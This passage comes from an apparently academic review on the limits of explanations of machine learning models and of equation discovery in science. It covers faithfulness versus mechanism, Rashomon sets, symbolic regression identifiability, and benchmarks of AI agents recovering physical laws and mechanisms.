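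The evidence therefore supports using explanations to find faults or, as Oh recommends, to suggest hypotheses, but not to certify a model or justify a decision about one person. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* likewise accepts explanation tools for debugging but argues that certification should rest on experts' checks of a system's performance. A bank that refuses a loan could tell the applicant that the model would have approved it with £5,000 more income. This is more reliable than a list of attributions because the bank can check it by running the model once.

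A proven limit on an explanation's error would justify more trust, but Oh cites results suggesting that one will be hard to obtain, because finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is computationally intractable for most nontrivial models. Blind trials could provide evidence without a proof. An independent team would plant many kinds of fault in realistic medical networks and ask doctors and engineers to find them with the help of explanations. If they found nearly all of the faults, including kinds they hadn't been warned about, then finding no faults in a model this way would start to count as evidence that it is safe to use.

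## Whether understanding a model tells us about nature

A perfect explanation method would show exactly how a black box works. That would be enough for a bank, because a rejected applicant wants to know why the bank's model turned them down. But a biologist who trains a network to recognise diseased tissue wants to learn about the disease, and an accurate account of the network helps only if the network's workings correspond to those of the disease.

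### Two checks that leave out the mechanism

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that accuracy and faithfulness can't supply this last step, however good they get. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with what the model computes. Neither check uses information about how nature produces the outcomes, so a model that copies the mechanism and one that merely gets the same answers can pass both equally well.

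Their easiest case is the study of Covid-19 X-rays that Grote also describes, in which the networks relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that indicate left and right. The saliency maps that showed this were faithful, since swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the maps highlighted the markers in the same way as the lungs. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

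Testing elsewhere exposed that fault, but it can't expose a proxy that holds everywhere. Oh and Jin give the patient's position as a possible example. In a hypothetical case, sick patients in every hospital lie down for their X-rays and healthy ones stand. Network A detects cloudy lungs, and network B detects whether the patient is lying down.

| Patient | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy lungs, lying down | Ill | Ill |
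| Clear lungs, standing | Healthy | Healthy |
| Cloudy lungs, standing | Ill | Healthy |

The networks agree on every patient in the first two rows, so their test results are identical no matter how many hospitals are included. One patient from the third row would show which network tracks the disease, but no such patient ever arrives. Somebody would have to edit cloudy lungs into the image of a standing patient, or find a ward that X-rays everyone in the same position. A radiologist who read a faithful explanation of network B would reject the network at once, but only because radiologists already know that posture isn't a lung disease. In a new field, researchers may not know which variable reflects what they are studying and which is only correlated with it.

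Even a model that is right about every possible case can work differently from the system it predicts. Suppose a flat crystal grows row by row, and each row has one more atom than the last. After n rows it has 1 + 2 + … + n atoms. A model that computes n(n + 1)/2 is always right, but a faithful explanation of it would describe multiplying and then halving, neither of which happens in the crystal. A second model that adds up the rows one at a time would be just as accurate, and it would match how the crystal grows. Someone who had never watched a crystal grow couldn't tell which model matched from their accuracy or the faithfulness of their explanations.

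One reply is that builders can force a model to share nature's structure. The network that led Pablo Lemos and colleagues to Newton's law of gravitation had to compute a force between each pair of bodies. Oh and Jin answer that the structure then comes from the builders' assumptions, not from the two checks. They add that an assumption about which parts interact doesn't settle how each part works. They are right, but the network still learned from the data how gravity weakens with distance. So scientists can learn something new about a mechanism from a model if they already know enough to restrict the model. Oh and Jin can accept this, since they deny only that the two checks are enough on their own.

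Accuracy at many hospitals is also some evidence that a model isn't relying on a proxy, because each new hospital rules out the proxies that fail there. How much confidence this justifies depends on how many proxies are left, and estimating that requires knowledge of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin do allow an explanation to suggest a hypothesis, provided scientists can test it or support it with existing theory or evidence from better-understood systems.

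### Readable models that tell different stories

Understanding a transparent model may not tell us about nature either. A one-line rule needs no separate explanation, but it can still describe a proxy. The rule about asthma and pneumonia, for example, described the hospitals' care rather than the disease. Many different rules may also fit the same data well. Breiman imagined two statisticians whose models both fit the data but "give different pictures of nature's mechanism".

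Suppose a crop's growth equals soil temperature, s, plus random noise, and air temperature, a, has no effect of its own. The two temperatures each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The noise also has a variance of 1. An analyst who doesn't know any of this fits linear models and measures their average squared error.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a model depends on a variable by scrambling it, here by giving each field the soil temperature of another field. Model reliance is

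reliance = loss with the variable scrambled / ordinary loss.

A value of 1 means the model doesn't depend on the variable, and 2 means scrambling it doubles the loss. For the model "growth = s", the ordinary loss is 1, the variance of the noise. After scrambling, the difference between two unrelated soil temperatures adds 2 to the loss, so the reliance is 3.

| Model of growth | Loss | Reliance on soil | Reliance on air |
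|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5s + 0.5a | 1.03 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a | 1.10 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 2s − a | 1.10 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

Anyone can read all four models, and their losses are within 10% of the lowest possible, so they all belong to the Rashomon set for that margin. But soil is the only factor that matters in the first model and has no effect in the third. In the fourth, warm air is bad for the crop.

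Fisher and colleagues therefore report model class reliance, the range from lowest to highest reliance across the Rashomon set. For linear models with a loss of at most 1.10, the range is about 1 to 8.1 for soil and about 1 to 2.7 for air. No good model in the class would rely on a variable if the top of its range were close to 1, and every good model would if the bottom were well above 1. Neither is true here, so the analyst should say that, at this margin, the data don't show which temperature matters.

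This is much better than publishing whichever model the software returned. It still doesn't identify causes, because models may need a variable only as a stand-in for something nobody recorded. If a hospital's records included posture but nothing about the lungs, every good model would rely on posture.

The range is more conclusive when the thing being studied is itself a model. Fisher and colleagues calculated how much an accurate model of COMPAS scores could rely on race and sex, using a broad class of flexible models. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. Unlike ProPublica, they didn't have to assume that COMPAS is linear, but they did assume that their class contains at least one good model that relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

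More data can reduce disagreement between explanations of equally good models. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared SHAP explanations of such models on five public datasets. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training cases and gradually converged as the number grew. But no number of cases guarantees agreement. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) used 2,131 driving scenes to train 100 boosted-tree models, whose performance differed by less than 2%, and selected 32 graph neural networks of similar quality. The models in each group still differed significantly in which features of a scene mattered.

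Agreement wouldn't prove that the models were right, either. With enough fields, the analyst could learn that soil temperature predicts growth slightly better than air temperature. But if the typical error of the soil thermometers were more than about a third of the natural variation between fields, air temperature would be the better predictor, and analysts everywhere would agree on the wrong variable.

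Rudin, a leading advocate of readable models, does not recommend using them to infer causes. A model can predict reoffending from past crimes even though those crimes don't cause it. Rudin prefers two other methods. The Rashomon Importance Distribution fits many good models to many resampled versions of the data and reports how each variable's importance is distributed across them. Almost Matching Exactly compares cases that are nearly identical except for the variable being studied. For instance, it could be used to study a pre-trial programme by comparing defendants who took part with others of similar age and criminal record who didn't.

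Matching is easy to follow because a reader can inspect the matched groups, but it accounts only for recorded variables. If an analyst matched pneumonia patients with and without asthma on age and symptoms, asthma would still look protective, because asthmatics received extra care that the matching would not account for.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Newton later explained why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict planets' positions would also learn Newton's explanation by itself. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of planet positions. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

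If the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed only a little extra training to predict forces, since force follows directly from the masses and the distance. The researchers trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions.

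The search should have returned Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but it returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search did recover Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself was working. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a collection of task-specific rules of thumb rather than a single law.

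This test may seem unfair because the simulated planets didn't pull on one another and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions contained very little information about one of the two masses in the formula. The researchers partly addressed this by including two true forces from every system in the test and repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/e^r, was still wrong. The transformer may still have contained something closer to Newton's law that this extra training failed to bring out. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how a model fills gaps in its data, as a possible explanation for the transformer's failure.

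The network of Lemos and colleagues found the right law from the same kind of data, but it had Newton's laws of motion built in. Together the two studies support Oh and Jin. A faithful explanation of the transformer would have described its rules of thumb, and the accuracy of its orbit predictions did not reveal that it relied on them. Vafa and colleagues could recognise the failure because they knew the right law. Researchers studying an unknown force would not know it, although they might become suspicious if five samples gave five different laws.

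### Pictures of black holes

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world into a virtual telescope the size of the Earth. The dishes collect only a small part of the signal, so very different images can fit the same data, and an algorithm has to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that the image is smooth. Analysis is slow. The 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used data from 2017, and an image from the 2018 data didn't appear until 2024. Machine learning could speed this up. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) asks whether astronomers should accept machine learning methods if nobody can follow how they work.

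They think astronomers can, if the training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities and researchers keep track of any bias the method introduces. The method must also work on objects that astronomers have already studied by other means. When it shows anything new, such as finer detail than before, its results must agree with those of independent methods. The telescope's team already works this way with conventional algorithms. The team trusts the ring because several of these algorithms point to it. The bright spots on the ring move when the method or its settings change, so the team treats their positions as artefacts.

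This doesn't contradict Oh and Jin, who accept that a good record can justify belief in a model's outputs. The image is an output, and the claim that there is a ring isn't about how the algorithm or the black hole works. Doboszewski and Elder also agree with Rudin that there are good reasons to prefer interpretable models in court, and note that a biased image of a black hole is unlikely to cause anyone serious harm.

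A method called PRIMO fails the last condition. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and produced an image of M87's black hole about twice as sharp as the original. The extra detail is finer than the telescope can resolve, so it comes from the simulations and can't be checked independently. PRIMO also used a mass estimate based partly on the 2019 image made from the same data, so its agreement with that image is weaker evidence than it looks. PRIMO doesn't use a deep network and is easier to follow than methods that do, so opacity isn't the main problem.

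Doboszewski and Elder worry most about opacity in the physics. To explain the images, astronomers simulate hot plasma in strong gravity, using equations that physicists can read. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the team compared its simulations with 11 observed properties. Six simulations passed every test at first, but each failed at least one in longer runs. Although the simulations are built from known laws, the team can't tell whether they failed because of missing physics, a wrong measurement or the numerical methods.

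### Experiments that separate the candidates

Scientists can get some of the missing information from independent theory, which can rule out some candidates without new data. For example, a plant scientist might reject "growth = 2s − a" because it implies that warmer air slows the crop's growth when the soil temperature stays the same.

Data from new conditions can rule out others. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that estimated how much matter a simulated universe contains from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, so whatever it had learned didn't carry over. For the crop, an analyst could look for fields where warm soil lies under cold air, perhaps near hot springs. But soil near hot springs may differ in other ways too, such as its minerals. (Competing equations raise the same problem, which the next section takes up.)

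Intervening is usually more convincing, because the experimenter decides which fields get the treatment. Suppose a researcher buries heating cables under 100 fields chosen at random, warms the soil by one unit and leaves another 100 fields alone. If the cables don't also warm the air, the four models in the table predict that growth will rise by 1, 0.5, 0 and 2 units. The measured difference would typically be off by about 0.2, so if the first model is right, the experiment would rule out the last two and make the second unlikely.

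A readable model has a practical advantage because researchers can work out from it which experiment would prove it wrong. An explanation of a black box can also suggest an experiment, as the study of pancreas tissue showed, but if the predicted result doesn't appear, the researcher won't know whether the model or the explanation was mistaken. Astronomers can't experiment on black holes, so they have to rely on new observations, theory and agreement between independent methods.

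Even a successful experiment explains the mechanism only to a certain level of detail. Heating the fields would show that soil temperature matters, but not whether the warmth acts on the roots or on the microbes around them. The researcher could find out by sterilising the soil in half of the fields and heating them again.

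## Whether a discovered equation is the right one

Symbolic regression returns the best formula it finds, but other formulas may fit the same measurements just as well and can still give different predictions for new ones. A better search program often can't prevent this, because the data lack the measurements that would distinguish the formulas.

### One wave, two equations

The Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation describes waves in a shallow channel:

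u_t + 6uu_x + u_xxx = 0.

Here u is the height of the wave in suitable units, u_t is how fast that height changes at a fixed place, and u_x and u_xxx are its first and third derivatives along the channel. One solution is a soliton, a single hump that travels without changing shape. *The Symmetries of Solitons* gives its form as

u = 2a² sech²(a(x − 4a²t)),

so the wave is 2a² high and moves at a speed of 4a², twice its height.

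A wave that travels at a constant speed c without changing shape obeys u_t + cu_x = 0, so a soliton of the KdV equation, u_t + 6uu_x + u_xxx = 0, also obeys this simpler equation. For a soliton with a speed of 4, the values half a unit ahead of the crest are u = 1.573, u_x = −1.454, u_xxx = 7.904 and u_t = 5.815. The left side of the simpler equation is then 5.815 − 4 × 1.454, and the left side of KdV is 5.815 − 6 × 1.573 × 1.454 + 7.904. Both are zero, apart from rounding, and the same is true at every other point.

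Samuel Rudy and colleagues described this problem in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations* (2016). A search that favours short equations will choose the simpler one, which is wrong. It predicts this wave perfectly but implies that every wave in the channel moves at a speed of 4, whereas under KdV a wave half as high moves half as fast.

Rudy and colleagues therefore recommend observing waves of more than one height. *Discover governing differential equations from evolving systems* (2023) reports a test with noise-free waves that moved at speeds of 5 and 1. Each wave on its own led to a simple equation with its own value of c. No single value of c fits both waves, whereas KdV does. With noise, the result is less tidy. *Discovering PDEs from Multiple Experiments* (2021) describes a search that combined data on one soliton with data on a pair, both with 10% noise, and returned

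u_t = −0.083u_x − 5.9uu_x − 0.99u_xxx.

The last two terms are nearly right, and the first is a small remnant of the simple equation.

Even with the second wave, a researcher can identify the right equation only among those built from terms the search allows. If the search allows division, u_t = −2uu_x − u_x³/u² also fits lone solitons of every speed exactly. It fails only where two waves overlap, so ruling it out requires recording a collision.

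### When a solution determines its equation

For the soliton with a speed of 4, u_xxx equals 4u_x − 6uu_x everywhere. Adding a multiple of the difference therefore changes nothing:

u_t = −4u_x + k(u_xxx − 4u_x + 6uu_x).

Setting k = 0 gives the simple equation, k = −1 gives KdV, and every other k fits equally well. Researchers can check for this ambiguity before they trust a result by evaluating all the candidate terms at many points and testing whether one term is a combination of the others. Noise makes the check harder because noisy measurements almost never combine exactly. In *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations*, Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024) provide thresholds for deciding whether an equation is unique despite the noise, and they identify cases with too much noise to tell.

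*Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (2022), by Philipp Scholl and colleagues, examines in general when a record of a system's behavior determines its equation uniquely. If the system's rate of change depends only on its current state, two equations fit the same record only if their difference is zero at every state the system visited. The equation is therefore unique if the only allowed function that is zero at all those states is zero everywhere.

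Consider a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x and speed y. In suitable units,

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x.

Whether the discovered equation is unique depends on the data and on which equations the researcher considers. If the weight starts at x = 1 and at rest, then x² + y² stays equal to 1. A researcher could add 5(x² + y² − 1) to the first equation, and it would fit equally well, since the added term is always zero on this path. Filming the weight for longer wouldn't show which equation is right. But if the researcher considers only linear equations, the answer is unique, because the only linear function that is zero on the whole circle is the zero function.

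Morina and Holler (2024), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, prove a related result for models that add a learned part to known physics. With complete, noise-free measurements, the learned part can be unique, but the data determine it only for states the system visited. For other states, its values depend on the regularisation, the modeller's rule for preferring some functions over others, such as small ones over large ones.

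### What chaos contributes

The more states a system visits, the fewer equations can fit its data. In *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) show that chaotic systems often visit enough states to identify their equations. They prove that one trajectory can determine the equation among all continuous ones exactly when some trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every possible state.

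The requirement is weaker if the search considers only analytic functions, which are very smooth functions such as polynomials and sines. A single trajectory then determines the equations of a chaotic system with d variables if the set on which its motion settles has a dimension above d − 1. The Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, meets this condition because it settles on a set with a dimension of about 2.06. No single trajectory can determine an analytic system that conserves a quantity such as energy, because, as with the spring, one can always add a term that is zero at the observed energy.

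The result rests on strong assumptions, namely noiseless measurements of every variable, an infinitely long recording of one trajectory and a search over every analytic equation. A further theorem allows some noise and a finite recording, but it requires a limited set of candidate functions and a system that mixes fast enough.

The paper's subtitle, "Discovery Requires Chaos", also claims more than the theorems do. Shumaylov and colleagues themselves give the example of a weakly damped system that spirals to a halt. It isn't chaotic, yet its trajectory determines its equation among analytic ones. Most searches also use a short list of terms. The standard equations for hares and foxes conserve a quantity, but one full noise-free cycle is enough to determine them if the search allows only the six terms in the earlier SINDy example. (If the populations barely change, the cycle is almost an ellipse,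 and a little noise then makes the answer ambiguous again.)

The theorems give a reason to be careful with benchmarks. Shumaylov and colleagues point out that the standard test systems are mostly chaotic, so methods may look more dependable on them than they would on an engine or a bridge, which engineers design not to be chaotic.

### How much noise is too much

Oscar Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues showed in 2023 that above a certain level of noise, no method can recover the true formula from the data alone. Longer formulas carry a penalty, so they have to fit the data better than shorter ones to be equally plausible. As noise increases, the true formula's advantage in fit shrinks while its penalty stays the same. Eventually even a constant becomes more plausible than the true formula.

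A rough version of the condition for preferring the true formula to a rival is

(n/2) × log(1 + D/s²) > C.

Here n is the number of measurements, s² is the variance of the noise, D is the average squared difference between the two formulas, and C is the extra penalty for the longer one. If the rival is a constant, D is the variance of the true formula's values. If C is 20, then with 100 measurements the true formula is preferable until the noise is about 1.4 times as large as the signal. With 10 measurements, that limit falls to about 0.14 times the signal.

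A rival that closely imitates the true formula has a much smaller D, so it is preferred to the true formula at a much lower level of noise. Such rivals are the main danger in practice, since few scientists will mistake a law for a constant. The limit also depends on which formulas a person favors at the start. A physicist with independent reasons to expect an inverse-square law needs less evidence for it.

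### The acceleration of galaxies

Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter, but a rival theory called Modified Newtonian Dynamics, or MOND, changes the laws of motion at low accelerations. The two theories differ in how tightly they constrain the radial acceleration relation, which connects the acceleration x that visible matter should cause with the acceleration g that astronomers infer from the motion. Under MOND, g equals x at high accelerations and √(g₀x) at low ones, where g₀ is a new constant of nature. Dark matter could produce a range of curves.

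Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, used 2,696 data points from 147 galaxies to look for the best formula. They generated every formula with up to nine nodes that could be built from a fixed set of operations, rather than sampling formulas as genetic programming does. They then fitted the constants in each of the 22.4 million formulas.

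They ranked the formulas by description length, which is the amount of information somebody would need to send the data with the formula's help:

description length = misfit + cost of the formula + cost of its constants.

A constant adds more to a formula's score if it has to be very precise. Scores are in nats, and only the differences between them matter: a formula that scores one nat lower is about 2.7 times as probable. In the table, x and g are in units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared.

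| Formula | Misfit | Formula and constants | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84(\|x − 0.02\|^0.38 + x) | −1279.1 | 28.5 | −1250.6 |
| \|0.64^x − 0.99\|^0.36 + x | −1279.9 | 32.1 | −1247.9 |
| Double power law | −1252.3 | 36.2 | −1216.1 |
| MOND, "Simple" version | −1217.3 | 22.5 | −1194.8 |
| MOND, "RAR" version | −1212.8 | 20.0 | −1192.7 |
| MOND, "Standard" version | −939.5 | 32.0 | −907.5 |

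At least 17 formulas beat all three of the usual MOND formulas, and the best one gets a probability of 93%. But it would be an odd law of nature, because at high accelerations g approaches 0.84x, where x is the pull of the visible matter, and Newton's law requires it to approach x. The second-ranked formula does approach x. Both formulas have a kink near x = 0.02, below which g rises as x falls. Desmond and colleagues found no feature in the data to account for the kink and think it probably comes from limiting the search to short formulas.

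They then tested the method on artificial data, generated from the "RAR" version of MOND with the same accelerations and uncertainties as the real data. Fifteen formulas had shorter description lengths than the true one. The best was 6.3 nats shorter, which makes it more than 500 times as probable. More data of the same kind wouldn't be enough, because some rivals also fitted slightly better than the true one. Astronomers would need smaller uncertainties or, preferably, measurements at lower accelerations. Desmond and colleagues conclude that these data can neither demonstrate nor rule out a law of this kind.

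In the real data the same MOND formula is 58 nats behind, far more than 6.3, so the real galaxies seem to depart from it. That isn't necessarily evidence against MOND, because the theory predicts that neighbouring galaxies affect the motion, and allowing for this improves the fit. The calculation also treats the points as independent, although an error in one galaxy's distance shifts all of its points together. Such shared errors can make the differences between formulas look more certain than they are.

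### A law is short only in the right variables

So far the researcher has known which quantities to measure. With a video, somebody first has to decide what to extract from the pixels, and a bad choice can hide a simple law. For a pendulum with angle φ, in suitable units,

d²φ/dt² = −sin φ.

Someone who records the horizontal position x = sin φ instead gets, for swings of less than 90 degrees,

d²x/dt² = −x√(1 − x²) − x(dx/dt)²/(1 − x²).

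Both equations describe the same motion, but a search is much more likely to find the first.

Kathleen Champion and colleagues proposed in 2019 to learn the variables and the equation together. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses each frame of a video into a few numbers and then redraws the frame from them. Champion and colleagues added SINDy to the training, so the loss was roughly

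Loss = error in redrawing the frames + error in predicting how they change + penalty on the equation's terms.

The penalty favors variables that make the equation short. From simulated video of a pendulum, the method found a variable z that obeys d²z/dt² = −0.99 sin z, which is almost exactly right. In another test, it had to recover the Lorenz system from 128 measurements. It returned an equation with the right number of terms but in an unfamiliar arrangement. Champion and colleagues shifted and rescaled the variables to get the usual form, which they could do because they already knew it. They had also set the number of variables in advance.

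Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues (2022) tried to find how many variables are needed to describe a physical system, using only video of it. They trained a network to predict the next frames and then estimated how many independent numbers its internal state contained. A double pendulum has four variables, the angle and speed of each arm, and the estimate was 4.7, which they considered close enough. Estimates for other familiar systems were also near the right number. For a lava lamp, where the right number is unknown, the estimate was about 8.

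The researchers couldn't name most of the variables. For the double pendulum, two of the four loosely matched the angles of the arms, but the other two matched nothing they tried, including speeds and energies. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones. Any reversible mixture of the right variables contains the same information, and training a network only to predict doesn't favor the mixture that people use.

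Variables that compress the data well may still not lead to a findable equation. In *Verifier-Guided Model Discovery for Physical Dynamical Systems with Pretrained Symbolic Transformers*, Faraji and Belardinelli (2026) reduced the swirling flow behind a cylinder to a few coordinates and searched for equations that govern them. The search's success did not depend only on how accurately the coordinates reproduced the flow. A preference for short equations, as in Champion's method, therefore helps, but it makes the "right" variables depend on which terms the researcher put in the library.

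### Ruling out rivals with physics

A scientist left with several equations can use outside knowledge to reject some, and the easiest test is to check units. This doesn't help with the soliton, because the constants in either equation can carry whatever units make the terms match, but it is more useful for the galaxies. In the top formula, |x − 0.02|^0.38 is an acceleration only if multiplied by a fixed acceleration to the power 0.62. In the units Desmond and colleagues used, that acceleration is 1, so it doesn't appear. In other units the formula would need two more nodes and would have exceeded the limit of nine. Part of its apparent simplicity therefore comes from the choice of units, though MOND's constant g₀ is also close to 1 in these units, so the value may not be a coincidence.

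Symmetries and conservation laws can rule out more. The altered equation for the spring no longer conserves energy once the weight starts from a different position, so a physicist who insists on conservation can reject it. But another rival survives:

dx/dt = (x² + y²)y, dy/dt = −(x² + y²)x.

The second rival equation conserves energy and fits the original motion exactly, but under it, a weight that starts twice as far out swings four times as fast. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that a known conservation law can make the equation unique, but only if the equation's form is also restricted. For the spring, that restriction rules out the second rival too, but it is a strong assumption and would be wrong for any real spring that stiffens as it stretches.

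Faraji and Belardinelli automated this kind of checking. Their program collects equations from several recordings and rejects any that blow up or give the wrong rhythm from a new starting point. For one oscillator, the typical error on eight unseen starting points fell from 1.21 to 0.0007. However, the equation that passed every check also had the lowest error across the recordings, so the program would have chosen it without the checks. Most of the improvement in this test probably came from using more recordings, as with the second soliton.

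### Probabilities over formulas

When several formulas remain, reporting all of them with their probabilities is more honest than publishing only the top-ranked one. Roy, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests*, present a method that keeps every formula whose probability is high enough. They prove that its predictions approach the true relationship as data accumulate. The proof doesn't guarantee a unique formula, since different expressions can give the same or nearly the same predictions.

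For the galaxy data, the top formula's 93% probability is its share among the 22.4 million formulas on the list. It doesn't cover formulas with ten nodes, and the large improvement from eight nodes to nine suggests that better ones exist. On the artificial data, the same calculation gave the true formula a tiny probability. Description length did guard against overfitting, since it ranked the true formula above a double power law that had four constants and fitted better. But it can't make up for information missing from the measurements, so with weak data it will often favour a short formula over the true one.

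### Choosing the next measurement

The most useful remedy is to take measurements where the remaining formulas disagree. At x = 0.001, below the lowest acceleration in the galaxy data (x = 0.0083), the top formula gives g ≈ 0.19, whereas the "RAR" version of MOND gives 0.034. Even a rough measurement there would distinguish them. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) mentions that weak lensing, the slight bending of light by galaxies, seems to extend the relation to much lower accelerations. If so, a curve that turns back up below x = 0.02 is probably wrong. The paper still calls for better measurements to decide whether the formula supports MOND.

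Whether data can identify the right equation also depends on what people measure. The force on a planet in a circular orbit at distance 1 from its star has constant strength, so 1/r, 1/r² and 1/r³ all fit equally well, however many years astronomers watch. At distance 2, the force per unit of mass on a second planet would be a half, a quarter or an eighth as strong, depending on which law is right. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) tests AI agents on this problem by keeping the law of force between two bodies the same and changing only what the agent can observe, so that the law is provably impossible to recover in one version and recoverable in the other. A good agent should notice which version it faces and say when the data can't determine the law.

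### The right law and the wrong mechanism

Even a correct equation can leave open how the system works. Suppose the concentration of a drug in the blood falls as e^(−0.3t). The kidneys might remove it at a rate of 0.1 and the liver at 0.2, or the other way round. The equation is the same in both cases, so blood samples alone cannot distinguish them. Measuring the drug in urine could, because it shows how much left through the kidneys.

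MechBench, which Zihan Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University released in 2026, tests whether AI agents can find both the law and the mechanism. According to 机器之心, the team altered 16 known mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science so that agents couldn't just recall a textbook answer. This produced 512 problems, with a core set of 80 for closer study. To check a proposed mechanism, agents must give an internal quantity that the law alone doesn't determine. For planets, that could be the acceleration towards the Sun. The team also searched for other plausible mechanisms that would produce the same observations, and removed the problems where it found one.

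| Agent, on the core set | Laws recovered | Mechanisms recovered | Mechanism missed despite the right law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.0% | 13.75% | 64.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 47.5% | 43.1% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent recovered 28 of the 80 laws and 11 of the mechanisms. Even when the team supplied the correct law, the agent found only 45% of the mechanisms, so finding the law wasn't the only obstacle. If the team's screening worked, the remaining failures came from the agents, not ambiguous data. The newer model more than tripled the share of mechanisms recovered, so the limit isn't fixed. But on the hardest problems, which had five alterations each, it recovered half of the laws and only an eighth of the mechanisms.

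Other tests also find a gap. *EurekaBench* (2026) reports that the strongest agents come close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but score much lower on scientific insight. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) asked agents to explain data in words. A separate language model then used each explanation to predict whether an outcome would rise, fall or stay the same under new conditions. This model scored 65% on easy tasks and 51% on hard ones when given the best agent's explanations, 88% and 83% when given a correct verbal description of the mechanism, and 38% and 40% when given explanations from other tasks.

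Sometimes a method fails because it can't express the right equation. *SysBio-SR* (2026) tests whether methods can recover the reactions in biological systems. A method scores 1 only if it finds every real reaction and adds no false ones. The best method scored 0.447 overall. For enzymes that follow the Michaelis–Menten law, in which the rate is a ratio such as Vs/(K + s), that method scored 0.059, and two others scored zero because their libraries contained no ratios.

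Finding the mechanism is useful in practice because the knowledge can carry over to new situations. In *Unsatz* (2026), agents investigated an invented world and then a second one that shared a mechanism with it. Agents that had a correct account of the first world solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for the others. In a control world where the mechanism played no part, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64.

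## When transparent models become too large to read

Most of the laws in the last section fit on one line, but other transparent models are much longer. A generalised additive model (GAM) may have dozens of curves, and a formula search may return an equation that fills half a page. Beyond some size, such models are too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Seeing the parts, working out a prediction, grasping the whole

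Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people mean several things when they call a model transparent. They may mean that each part makes sense on its own, as when every question in a decision tree is about something a doctor recognises. They may also mean that a person can work out a prediction by hand in a reasonable time, or that a person can take in the entire model at once.

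These abilities don't always go together. A full decision tree with 12 levels of questions has 4,096 leaves, but each prediction requires answering only 12. A clerk could use the tree to classify a patient in a minute without knowing how it would classify anyone else. Lipton concluded that no kind of model is inherently readable, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these distinctions, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that people can work through them.

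The table compares three invented models. Each lookup, comparison or step of arithmetic counts as one operation. The score has five yes-or-no lines. The GAM has 40 curves of 32 steps each and 20 of the 780 possible pair terms, each a grid of 32 × 32 cells. The formula has 60 nodes: 28 variables and constants, 27 operations that combine two numbers, and 5 functions such as sine.

| | Five-line score | GAM | 60-node formula |
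|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per prediction | 10 | 121 | 32 |
| Numbers in the whole model | 6 | 21,761 | at most 28 |
| Where to look for the effect of age | One line | One curve and any surfaces with age | Possibly everywhere |

The formula takes about a quarter as much work as the GAM to run by hand, but the effect of a variable such as age is easier to read from the GAM, where it has its own curve. In the formula, age might appear in three places, once inside a sine, and its effect might depend on every other variable. Adding pair terms to the GAM gradually removes this advantage. With all 780 pair terms, a prediction would take 1,641 operations, and each variable would appear on 39 surfaces as well as its own curve.

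### People running models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network on made-up data with at most five variables. For the regression and the network, on-screen boxes led people through the arithmetic. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new yes-or-no answer, without providing boxes for the new calculation. The results cover the 930 people who said they had really tried and who passed a simple addition test.

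| Model | Right at first | Right after the change | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

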